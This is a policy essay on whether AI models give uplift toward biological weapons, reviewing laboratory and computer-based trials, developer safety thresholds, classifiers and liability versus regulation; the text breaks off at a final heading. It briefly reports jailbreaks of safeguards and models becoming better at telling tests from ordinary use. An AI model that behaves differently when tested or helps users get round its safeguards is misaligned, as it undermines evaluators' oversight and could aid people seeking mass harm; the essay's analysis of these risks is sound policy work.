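# Direct Controls and Developer Audits as Protections Against AI-Assisted Biological Weapons

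## The threat, the models and two kinds of control

A biological weapon is a bacterium, virus, toxin or other biological agent used deliberately to make people, animals or crops ill. The Biological Weapons Convention, an international treaty, prohibits such weapons, but it has no verification protocol and so no equivalent of the inspectors who account for nuclear material. Much of the practical protection has come from how hard these weapons are to make. The knowledge is specialised, some of the materials are regulated, and few people have the necessary laboratory skills.

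Artificial intelligence may weaken the part of that protection that depends on knowledge. In 2023 a White House executive order called for tests of whether AI could lower the barriers to developing biological and other weapons of mass destruction, and the companies that build the most capable models now run such tests before release. The same abilities are useful in medicine, so a control that takes an ability away from attackers will usually take it away from some researchers too. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, researchers used AI models of proteins to predict how well variants of the virus would spread and evade immunity, and to speed up work on vaccines.

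### From intention to attack

An attack has to pass through several stages. In planning, the would-be attacker chooses an aim and an agent. Acquisition means obtaining that agent, or the materials and equipment to make it, and production means making enough of it. Weaponisation turns the product into something that stays harmful outside the laboratory and can reach its victims. Release is the attack itself. Analysts divide this process differently. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) follows it from information gathering and biological design through procurement, synthesis, testing and scale-up to release, which covers the laboratory steps in more detail.

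The chain matters because the effect of help at one stage depends on the chance of success at the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person has a one-in-two chance of getting the planning right and a one-in-a-hundred chance of getting through everything after it. If these chances are independent, the chance of a completed attack is one in two hundred. An AI system that made the planning flawless would only double that chance, whereas help with the later stages could multiply it many times over. Real stages are less independent than this, since a better plan makes laboratory work easier. But the example shows why researchers care so much about where in the chain an AI system helps, and why a high score on a written biology test is, by itself, limited evidence of how much a system raises the chance of an attack.

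Who the attacker is matters as much. Novices, who have no biological training, lack nearly everything they would need, including the ability to tell a good answer from a bad one. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university biology may gain more from an AI system than novices do, because they can ask sharper questions and judge the replies. Organised groups can pool skills and equipment, so they can act on information more readily than a lone individual. States already have substantial capabilities and so have less to gain in relative terms, but a modest improvement to a well-equipped programme could still do more damage than a large improvement in an amateur's abilities. Chan and colleagues also include insiders, who have legitimate access to a laboratory or a model. This ranking rests more on reasoned judgement than on measurement, and the second *International AI Safety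 Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a continuing dispute over whether AI mainly enables novices or mainly makes experts more efficient.

The dispute matters for control because a measure that works against one kind of actor may not work against another. A model that refuses dangerous questions may stop a novice with no other source of help, but it will do little against a state that can build or modify its own model. Identity checks that exclude anonymous users will not stop an insider with real credentials.

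*Uplift* is researchers' term for the extra ability a person gains from an AI system compared with existing tools such as internet search. It depends on those tools as much as on the model, so even an alarming answer gives no uplift if the user could have found it just as easily in a textbook. Trials to date have found more uplift on computer-based tasks than in laboratory work.

The choice of baseline affects how dangerous a model appears. For an openly released model, Chan and colleagues would compare what an adversary can do with it against what published genetic sequences and search tools already allow. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has proposed a scheme in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) for grading jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards. The scheme counts other, weaker AI models among the existing tools. This is sensible for deciding whether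 one flaw in one product needs urgent repair. It would mislead as a measure of the overall danger, because each model in a series could show little uplift over the last while the series as a whole greatly increased what users could do.

### Two types of model and two ways of releasing them

General-purpose language models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly from text and answer in text. They can explain a method, bring together findings from scattered papers, write code and suggest why an experiment failed. Biological AI models, also called biological design tools, learn from biological data such as DNA or protein sequences and predict or design biological material. Evo 2, a model of DNA, learned from about nine trillion base pairs (the paired letters of the genetic code) from all domains of life. Researchers used it and its predecessor to write complete genomes for a small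 virus that infects bacteria, and 16 of the resulting viruses were viable in the laboratory. This is still a long way from a weapon, and Chan and colleagues note that no published study has yet shown AI designing a new human pathogen from end to end, with experiments to confirm the result.

Language models and biological models call for different safeguards. A developer can train a language model to recognise and decline dangerous requests, because the wording of a request often reveals its purpose. A biological model typically receives a sequence or structure and returns another, with no statement of the user's purpose on which to base a refusal. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), drawn up by a consortium of leading developers, lists refusal training and request monitoring as common for language models but only theorised for biological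 ones. One obstacle is the lack of a settled account of what makes a designed sequence a "dangerous output". Safeguards for biological models therefore depend mainly on controlling the training data, access to the models, and the conversion of designs into physical DNA.

The types are also becoming harder to tell apart. Developers increasingly connect language models to biological tools, so that a user can ask in plain English for an analysis that once required specialist software skills. Bengio and colleagues point out that little research has examined how much easier this makes the tools to use, or how it affects the overall risk.

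Whether most safeguards can operate depends on how a developer releases a model. A hosted model runs on computers that the developer or its cloud partners control, and users reach it through a website, an app or a programming interface. Because every request passes through this system, the developer can log or block requests, close the accounts behind them or quickly replace the model. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can download, run and modify. People who run it on their own machines can use it without being monitored, and can also fine-tune it, meaning train it further on data of their choosing. Some arrangements fall between the two, such as giving the parameters only to researchers vetted by the developer.

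Chan and colleagues call every safeguard they discuss unenforceable once the weights are open. This is right for filters, account bans and identity checks, which all depend on the developer running the service. It is a little too strong for safeguards inside the model. If the developer left hazardous material out of the training data, the downloaded copy has the same gap, and a user has to do some work to fill it. This protection is partial, since fine-tuning has restored some of the missing ability in experiments.

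The two distinctions overlap, because the leading companies host their most capable language models while many biological models are open. A survey that both reviews cite counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries and assessed 57 of the most advanced in detail. About 23% of those had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of that group were fully open source, though this is only roughly eight tools out of thirteen. A separate survey of 375 biological tools found that only 3% had safeguards of any kind. Some developers do restrict access. Google DeepMind, for example, limits AlphaProteo, which designs proteins, to selected researchers. But a policy that deals only with chatbots does not cover most of the biological models.

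### What a safeguard does, and who requires it

Direct control fixes what a model can do, what it will output or who may use it. Examples include leaving hazardous papers out of the training data, filtering answers and checking users' identities at sign-up. Indirect control acts on the developer's procedures, disclosures or incentives and leaves the choice of safeguards to the developer. It usually starts from a safety framework, a published policy in which a developer states which capabilities trigger which safeguards. A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each added safeguards to new models under such policies, in several cases because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help. Indirect control can also include a conformance audit, an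 independent check of whether a developer does what its own framework, a standard or a law requires.

Whether a control is direct or indirect depends on what it does, not on who requires it or checks it. Developers impose most direct controls on themselves. By July 2025, all the member companies of the Frontier Model Forum had named refusal training and automated monitoring of requests in their frameworks, though the forum still classed identity verification as experimental or proposed. Governments can impose indirect controls by legislating about procedures without regulating model outputs.

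| | The developer decides | The government requires |
|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Voluntary trusted access: Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5 only to partners it trusts | Order restricting users: in June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and its sister model, Fable 5 |
| Indirect control | Voluntary safety framework: OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties safeguards to levels of capability | Statutory audit: a law makes an independent auditor check whether a developer follows its framework |

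Both entries in the top row concern the same product. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share one underlying model. Anthropic gave Fable 5 strong safeguards for general use and released Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small group for defensive cybersecurity. The Mythos 5 release was an example of trusted access, a programme that gives vetted users capabilities withheld from the general public. Three days later, a government order changed the list of permitted users. The concern in that case was software vulnerabilities, not biology, but the form of control would be the same for either.

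The bottom row needs one refinement because a legislature can impose a duty to have a safety framework without imposing a duty to let an outsider check it. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a policy blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), reports that three American states have enacted statutes on safety frameworks.

### One classifier under three regimes

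A classifier is a separate model that checks requests or answers and blocks or flags those it rates as dangerous. Many classifiers score each message by how likely it is to be harmful, and someone has to choose the score at which blocking begins. Lowering that cut-off catches more of the dangerous requests but also turns away more students and vaccine researchers. Anthropic says it sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that are probably benign, as a deliberate safety margin, and that it made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

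A developer acting alone to put this sort of classifier on biology questions decides which topics it covers, where to set the cut-off and when to change either. The developer can also loosen these restrictions when customers complain. Several companies, acting alone, added filters against weapons-related requests in 2025.

If a law requires an audit instead, the classifier may be the same, but the auditor checks whether it runs on all the traffic the developer promised to cover in its framework, whether the developer tested it as described, and whether anyone quietly switched it off for a large client. A weak classifier passes the audit if the developer promised little in its framework.

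Under prescription, a regulator decides what the classifier must achieve. It might list the categories of request to block or set a minimum share of test attacks that the classifier has to stop. The developer still does the engineering but no longer decides how much risk is acceptable. An auditor must still check whether the developer met the rule, but now measures against a public standard instead of the company's own.

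In June 2026 the US government came close to prescribing a safeguard. It ordered the suspension of access to Fable 5 after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way past the model's safeguards. The government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic then worked with officials on a new classifier, which by the company's figures blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests than before. The government lifted the order on 30 June. It had shaped a safeguard by negotiating over one product, but had published no standard that other developers could follow.

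### The question of severity

Biological harm may be severe enough to justify prescribing safeguards instead of auditing the ones developers choose for themselves. ARI argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no existing or proposed law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risk. ARI campaigns for stricter federal rules, so its claim should be read with that in mind. Still, the claim identifies the weakness of a conformance audit, which a developer can pass by following a framework that was too lax from the start. Confirming that the developer followed its framework would be of little use after an irreversible outbreak.

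A rule that prescribes a particular safeguard technique could hold developers to it after something better has arrived. The Frontier Model Forum warns that techniques which look promising today may be replaced as research advances. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that statutes should cover large AI developers rather than particular models or uses. This approach, entity-based regulation, applies to a company because of its own features, such as its research spending. It determines which companies the law covers but not what they must do. A statute aimed at large developers could require them to publish a framework, or to run a biology classifier on every model they host. Neither requirement alone would cover a small laboratory that puts a biological model online for anyone to download.

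## How much AI systems help a would-be weapon maker

Evidence on how much AI systems help would-be weapon makers comes from experiments with volunteers, tests of the models themselves, and some misuse cases that Anthropic has found on its own service. In the experiments, volunteers attempt harmless tasks that require similar skills, and researchers compare those who have a language model with those who have only the internet.

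The first studies found little benefit from AI. At the start of 2024, RAND, an American research organisation, published an experiment in which groups planned a hypothetical biological attack. The groups with language models did not produce significantly more viable plans than the groups with only the internet. Hyperdimensional, a policy newsletter, based an early sceptical argument on this experiment. OpenAI's trial of GPT-4 in the same year, with 50 biologists and 50 students, also found gains too small to distinguish from chance. Both studies tested only work on paper, and the models they used are now long out of date. Two more ambitious studies, published within days of each other in February 2026, seem at first to disagree.

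### A trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial run by Active Site, a non-profit research group, which followed 153 people through eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Half the participants came from biological subjects, but none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet, with access to language models blocked. The models ran without safety classifiers, so these filters did not hold the participants back.

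The five tasks together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants practised measuring small volumes of liquid, grew human cells, assembled pieces of DNA, produced a harmless virus and measured RNA. The researchers gave them goals and an inventory that included materials they did not need, but no instructions. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had made them. Before the trial, the researchers registered their main measure of success, which was completing the three central tasks: growing the cells, assembling the DNA and producing the virus.

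Four of the 77 people with language models managed this (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with language models cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by two and a half. The estimate is this imprecise because only nine people succeeded. The trial's designers had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, and forecasters who had not seen the results expected 12% and 27%. At the rates that actually occurred, the researchers calculate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. The main result is therefore weak evidence that the models were useless, though it is somewhat better evidence that the work was hard.

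The group with language models did better on most of the smaller measures. In that group, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the difference was statistically significant, at 79.7% compared with 62.5%. People with language models also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. The researchers divided the later tasks into 22 steps, and the language-model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

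The often-quoted figure of 1.4 times uplift comes from a further analysis that the researchers added because so few people had finished. They fitted one statistical model to all five tasks, treating the tasks as related and allowing for differences in ability between participants. They estimated that a novice with a language model is 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind as one without, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Under the statistical model's assumptions, the probability that the effect is positive is 85.5%.

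This estimate deserves less weight than the registered result because it was not planned in advance and depends on how similar the tasks are. For the three central tasks, the observed ratio was below one, but the estimate is 1.32 because it also draws on tasks where the language-model group did better. The upper limit is still useful because it implies that, if the assumptions are roughly right, the language models of mid-2025 were not making novices three or ten times as likely to succeed at a laboratory task.

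The Frontier Model Forum, a consortium of AI developers, helped pay for the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. AI companies had an interest in a low figure. The researchers say the funders had no authority over the design, and advance registration and blind assessment left little room for that interest to affect the main result.

### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

Why the effect was small matters when choosing a control. A better model might not help novices much if they failed because they lacked hands-on practice, but the next release could remove the obstacle if they failed because the models gave them bad advice.

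The usual explanation is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain through practice and find hard to put into words, such as how to recognise healthy cells or keep a sample free of contamination. The trial gives this explanation some support. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, and Hong and colleagues suggest that people may learn manual techniques better by watching than by reading.

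Other findings from the same trial do not fit this explanation well. Growing cells depends heavily on tacit knowledge, yet more than half of the internet-only group managed it, many more than the researchers had expected. Assembling DNA proved much harder. Participants had to choose the right fragments and reagents, which is largely a matter of reasoning about sequences, and the models often made the wrong choice. People with language models requested their first materials sooner than the others but chose correctly about as often.

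In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) analysed the participants' conversations with the models. The analysis, a joint project of RAND and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk, found that the models often gave incorrect advice, including the wrong fragments and the wrong method of joining them, but that the accuracy of advice had risen by 2026. They conclude that missing tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, similarly said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". A novice is unlikely to notice such an error and may spend days acting on it.

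The trial's low figure will therefore become outdated sooner than if clumsiness had been the only problem. But even if a newer model answers an old question correctly, the participant may still misread the answer, contaminate the sample or fail to ask the next question. In the trial, 40% of the people with language models never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and those who used the models more heavily were no more successful at growing cells. The transcripts show one cause of failure, but not how many people would have succeeded without it.

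Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), writing for SecureBio, argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills, and that security specialists therefore rely too much on attackers' inexperience. This is a judgement informed by about 60 years of combined laboratory work, not a measurement. The results for cell growing support it, but only about one participant in seventeen finished the central tasks, even with an equipped laboratory, eight weeks to try and no need to hide.

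### Novices at a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave eight sets of biology problems to 57 novices, who worked entirely on computers. Ten had backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy and alternated between working with and without language models. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and each worked either with or without the models throughout. Some tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

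The novices were 4.16 times as accurate with language models as without them (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with language models outscored experts using the internet on three of the four problem sets for which those expert scores were available. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting information relevant to misuse, despite the models' safeguards.

One of the problem sets, SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, consists of 322 questions about what has gone wrong in an experiment and how to fix it. According to Hindustan Times, leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, and novices with language models scored 28%. Recent models working alone scored between 55% and 61%. The novices did much worse than the models they could consult, which suggests that they either did not know how to ask or did not know which answers to trust.

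The headline multiple needs some care because the same paper reports a roughly fourfold gain on the problem set where the gain was largest, so the gain in raw scores on a typical set must have been smaller. A few participants also found some of the questions online, and the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. On the other hand, both groups received the key scientific paper at the start of a long virology task, which probably narrowed the gap between them. The limitations seem unlikely to explain all of such a large difference.

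This study found much more uplift than the laboratory trial, although participants in both used models of the same generation, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4. The difference was in the work. In a written test, an expert has already noticed the problem and described it in the right terms, and the task ends with the correct answer. In a laboratory, the novice repeatedly has to notice that something is wrong, describe it, judge the model's reply and carry it out by hand, and one unnoticed mistake can spoil weeks of work. A score of 28% beats the experts on a hard test, but someone who made the right decision that rarely would not get far through a long procedure.

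Both results can therefore be right. A language model might make a person several times better at answering questions about experiments but only slightly more likely to complete one. The evidence for uplift is therefore strongest at the stages that consist of finding and combining information, and much weaker for production.

### What developers say about their own models

AI developers reached their conclusions before either study appeared. In July 2025, OpenAI began treating a model as "High" in biology under its Preparedness Framework as a precaution. That level is for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm, and OpenAI did not claim to have shown that the model had reached it.

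A company that adds safeguards because it "cannot rule out" a danger is acknowledging the limits of its tests. Those limits may be a good reason for stronger safeguards when the possible harm is very large, but they are not further evidence that the danger exists. Commentators who cite these classifications as proof of uplift read too much into them.

In Anthropic's trials, novices planning how to acquire a biological weapon did notably better with its models. Zhang and colleagues report that this result contributed to the stricter safety level Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 in 2025. They also note that some earlier uplift studies had only eight to ten participants.

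By 2026 Anthropic was using two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower, CB-1, concerns help with known weapons, and the company had tightened its protections against such help in 2025. The higher, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. In the accompanying system card, which reports test results, it stated that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It nevertheless judged that the model had not crossed CB-2.

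These statements are consistent, because a model could save a capable team a great deal of time without enabling it to make something new. But the placement of the threshold matters, because a safeguard tied only to CB-2 would not have applied to a model that its own developer believed could significantly help a well-resourced attacker. Anthropic both set the threshold and decided whether the model had reached it.

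Researchers outside the AI companies have tested some of the relevant abilities. Hindustan Times reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, found in December 2025 that major models could reliably write protocols for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments. In the same month, two RAND scientists showed that commercially available models could assist with a difficult stage of assembling a virus's genetic material. These findings make the companies' caution more credible, but they don't measure what a novice could do with the models' output.

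Bengio and colleagues drew on experts nominated by more than 30 countries, but they reviewed existing research rather than repeating the companies' tests. They warn that models have become better at distinguishing tests from ordinary use, so pre-release tests may miss a dangerous ability. Some of the outside checks also involve the same organization. SecureBio created the virology test that has influenced companies' decisions, its staff helped write the computer-based study, and it took part in the reanalysis of the laboratory trial. This does not suggest the work is bad, but agreement between these sources is weaker evidence than it would be if they were unconnected.

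### Viruses designed by a biological model

Evidence on biological AI models, by contrast, mostly shows what experts can design with them, not how much the models improve a given person's performance. The best-known result is a set of 16 working bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) whose genomes researchers wrote with the Evo models. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes this as the first time generative AI had helped compose a complete, functional genome.

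Designing a whole viral genome is harder than designing a single protein, because the parts of a genome have to work together in a living cell. AI has now done it, which removes one reason for reassurance, the belief that AI could suggest changes to a virus but not write a whole one.

The phage result has limited bearing on weapons. Phages attack bacteria, not people. They are also easy to test, because laboratory bacteria grow quickly and researchers can soon see whether a design kills them. A human virus would have to infect human cells, survive the immune system and spread from person to person, and killing bacteria in a dish provides almost no evidence that a design could do any of these. Specialists in well-equipped laboratories made and tested the phages. The result shows a capability that someone with the relevant skills could use, but it does not measure uplift, because no comparison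 group attempted the same task with older methods.

Whether people without those skills could use it depends partly on language models. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, tested this at RAND with seven leading models set up as agents that could browse the web, run software and carry out multi-step tasks. Many scored around 80% when asked to name a suitable biological tool for a stated function. They did worse when they were given a realistic design problem and had to work out what was needed.

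The researchers then had the agents operate two biological tools, one that predicts how viral proteins may evade immunity and one that designs proteins. The agents could run the tools, but most could not do so consistently, and many failures came from mishandled data. More biological detail in the request did not reliably improve the results. Leading hosted models often refused tasks that involved viral proteins. Language models may therefore enable people to use these tools who could not have run them before, but for now those users would also need to recognise when the output was wrong.

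### The sceptics and the newer models

Sceptics first point out that an attack takes more than information. In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera accepts that language models help with research and planning but argues that most of the later steps are physical and require equipment and experience. She notes that the laboratory trial used a virus simpler than influenza and did not cover release. Participants also did not have to find materials or set up a laboratory. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that unleashing a deadly agent takes more than putting genetic material into cells and hoping for a virus. Hyperdimensional concluded that governments should control equipment, DNA suppliers and laboratories instead of AI models.

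Olvera also multiplies the chances of success at each step. With seven steps at 50% each, the chance of completing all seven is below 1%, so help with one or two steps makes little difference.

This is correct, but the same arithmetic can support the opposite conclusion. Suppose a model multiplied the chance of success at every step by 1.4, the laboratory trial's estimate for a typical task. Each step's chance of success would rise from 50% to 70%, and the chance of completing all seven would rise from about 0.8% to about 8%, a tenfold increase from a modest improvement at each step. Real steps are not independent, and nobody has shown that models help equally with all of them. The two sides disagree about whether AI helps with the physical steps, and the trial's results are consistent with a wide range of answers.

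Sceptics also complain that warnings about AI and biology seldom specify who would do what. David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that people should first ask why there is so little terrorism. Part of his answer is that most people do not want to commit it, and those who do seldom have the biological expertise and resources. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, starts from the same observation but argues that if attacks are rare because few people have both the motive and the skill, a technology that supplies the skill removes that protection.

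Uplift trials cannot settle that disagreement because they measure ability, not motive. With a threat model, which specifies an attacker, an aim and the steps between them, researchers would at least know which trial to run. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biotechnology at RAND, says the risk along the whole pathway is very hard to test and that researchers rely on snapshots of parts of it. Those snapshots include very little on skilled people in a laboratory, even though such people may gain more from a model than novices do.

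The main reply to the sceptics is that the two large studies used models from 2025. When the laboratory trial began in June of that year, the leading systems were Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, which are several generations behind those of late 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate for frontier models.

Nobody appears to have published a randomised laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. The closest study is a trial in which 33 PhD-level biologists wrote protocols, reported in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026). Those with the model averaged 0.64 and those with only the internet averaged 0.37, but even the best protocols were not fully viable. The gain is substantial for people who already knew a good deal, but Anthropic was testing its own product, and no one had to make a protocol work in a laboratory.

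Tests of the newer models without human partners give a mixed picture. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested AI agents on 20 real decisions from the records of drug-discovery and genomics laboratories, giving them the evidence available at the time and asking for the next step. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the test's criteria. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, though a one-sentence hint often showed that they had the relevant knowledge. The test comes from a small company, Gamow Labs, and each agent attempted each task only once. If the finding holds up, it suggests that experts will get more from these models than novices will, because experts can supply the hint.

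OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a test of 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data. The company made it because older tests use tidy images chosen for publication, whereas laboratory work is full of failed experiments and conflicting observations. Tests like these should predict practical help better than exam questions do, but they still don't include a person doing the lab work.

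Repeating the laboratory trial would not be especially expensive. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models and employs one of the trial's senior authors, puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for one leading written biology test. Adding another model costs little once participants have been recruited. It is harder to find people who can run such a study well and to finish before the models change. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends repeating these trials, ideally every six months.

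Even a much larger effect in such a trial would not increase the danger proportionally. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters what it would mean if a future repeat found that language models made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is opinion, and the forecasts for the original trial were far off. If their estimate is roughly right, the barriers sceptics point to outside the laboratory tasks would offset more than half of the increase, but not all of it.

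## Why the scale of the harm affects the choice of control

An engineered outbreak could kill so many people that even a small rise in its probability would be a serious harm, and advocates of direct control often start from this point. A government facing a severe risk can let victims sue the developer afterwards, require the developer to plan and document its own precautions, or dictate the precautions itself. Scholars of law and economics have long compared these options in fields such as pollution, food safety and chemical manufacturing, and have identified which features of a risk, besides its size, should decide the choice.

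### Why lawsuits deter too little

Tort law lets injured people sue for compensation, which gives companies a reason to be careful. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes. Under negligence, the more common rule, it pays only if it took less care than the courts require. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008) shows that either rule leads a company to take the right amount of care if courts make no mistakes, victims always sue and the company can pay in full.

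Those conditions often fail. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) identifies four considerations for choosing between lawsuits and safety rules: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run.

Economists call a company judgment-proof when it cannot pay in full for the harm it causes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model creates a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an outbreak that does $1 trillion in damage, and that a safeguard costing $200 million a year would halve that chance. The safeguard would prevent an expected $500 million of harm a year, well above its cost. But a developer with $100 billion in assets cannot lose more than that. If victims also have only a 50% chance of suing successfully, the safeguard would save the developer just $25 million a year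 in expected payments under strict liability. Negligence gives a somewhat stronger incentive because a developer that takes the required care owes nothing, but avoiding all liability is still worth only $50 million a year.

An even chance of a successful suit may be an overestimate. After an outbreak, investigators first have to establish that someone caused it. In *Deterrence by Resilience*, a 2026 report from Harvard's Belfer Center, Sherwood Randall recommends a national capability to distinguish between natural, accidental and deliberate outbreaks and find their source. Better forensic work might trace an outbreak to a laboratory, but it would not necessarily show which AI model, if any, had advised the people working there.

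Victims who did identify the model would still have to prove legal causation. Courts usually hold a defendant responsible only for foreseeable harm, and, as *Acting with AI* (2026) explains, a developer cannot predict which mistaken answer a model will give to a new request. A developer's general awareness of danger can establish a duty of care, but it does not determine how to divide the blame between developer and user. Foreseeability may be less of an obstacle for biological weapons than for most AI harms, because developers name that danger in their safety frameworks. Dividing the blame is harder. One likely defence, which *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) discusses, is that a user who jailbreaks a model breaks the chain of causation. The paper proposes accepting this defence only for sophisticated jailbreaks, so that a developer could not protect a model weakly and then blame the user.

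Courts could raise damages to make up for the culprits who escape liability. Shavell calculates that if only half of those responsible have to pay, doubling the damages restores the right incentive. Higher damages have no effect on a company that could not pay the original sum. Compulsory insurance could make more money available, and an insurer that could see how careful a developer was would set its premium accordingly. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) reports that brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most of the AI losses seen so far, but this expectation does not extend to catastrophes. For a narrow class of catastrophic accidents, the paper favours liability that is strict, limited and exclusive to the developer. A limit makes the risk easier to insure, but the developer then need not worry about harm above it. The proposal is also meant for accidents, and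 a deliberate attack by a customer is a different kind of event.

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025), which covers companies that modify other developers' models, presents tort law as a useful supplement to regulation. It notes that tort law targets only realised risks, not speculative ones, because it imposes liability only after harm has occurred. This timing is a weakness when the harm is catastrophic. The prospect of paying damages can make a company careful beforehand, but it has little effect on a developer that does not believe in the risk, and a lawsuit after a pandemic comes too late to change that developer's mind.

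### What the regulator does not know

A safety rule binds a developer regardless of its assets or how hard the harm is to trace, but the people who write the rule may know too little. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) formalises this. Let x be a company's spending on care, p(x) the probability of an accident given that spending, and h the harm an accident would do. Society does best if the company minimises x + p(x)h. A company that has assets y and expects to be sued with probability q will instead minimise x + p(x) × q × min(h, y), where min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the company's assets.

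Each company knows its own h. The regulator knows only how h varies across the industry, so it sets a single standard suited to a company of average risk. Safer companies then spend too much on care and more dangerous ones too little. Regulation still does better than liability if q or y is low enough, or if the companies pose similar risks.

This result supports the core of the argument from severity. Once the possible harm exceeds what any developer could pay, liability becomes a weaker deterrent, and even a poorly informed regulator may do better. But Shavell assumes that every company obeys the standard and that the regulator knows how much each extra dollar of care reduces the risk, which nobody knows for AI safeguards. Developers also differ widely, so a standard suited to the average developer could burden a university team that models plant proteins while requiring too little of the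 company with the most capable model. Entity-based regulation reduces this variation by covering only large developers, although a developer's size is an imperfect guide to biological hazard.

Developers usually know more than governments about the risks of AI models, but governments have a stronger motive to act on them. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, AI companies tend to learn of serious risks long before governments can respond, yet they have often not restricted their own valuable models. A commentary in War on the Rocks adds that government and industry have no established way to share information about biological risks, although they have more developed arrangements for cyberattacks.

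Governments may be better informed than companies in some respects. Intelligence agencies, for example, might know which groups are seeking biological weapons. In an extension of his model, Shavell shows that a regulator with information the companies lack can correct for their tendency to underestimate a danger.

Using liability and regulation together is often best. In Shavell's model, the fear of lawsuits makes the riskier companies do more than the standard requires, so the regulator can set the standard lower than it would under regulation alone. But if the probability of a lawsuit (q) or the company's assets (y) are too low, adding liability to regulation makes no difference.

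The scale of the harm also affects the value of proposals to protect developers from liability in return for certification or audits. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball proposes that developers who obtain private certification should receive protection from tort claims over users' misuse of their models. Sherwood Randall would also offer liability protection, along with tax credits and preference in government purchasing, to organisations that adopt independent audits and other safeguards, but would add these incentives to binding safety requirements. For mass-casualty attacks, granting immunity sacrifices little deterrence because liability provides little to begin with. It may also achieve little, since a developer will not do much in return for immunity from claims it never expected to pay. Immunity is worth more to developers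 for smaller, more common harms, but the public also gives up more by granting it.

Another argument for advance standards does not depend on the developer's assets. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, point out that when courts make errors, unpredictable litigation discourages innovation and other useful activity. Society may then gain by assessing in advance how risky companies are and setting safety standards accordingly. A clear rule on biology questions could reassure a developer that would otherwise refuse to help vaccine researchers for fear of a lawsuit.

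### Prescribing a technology, a result or a process

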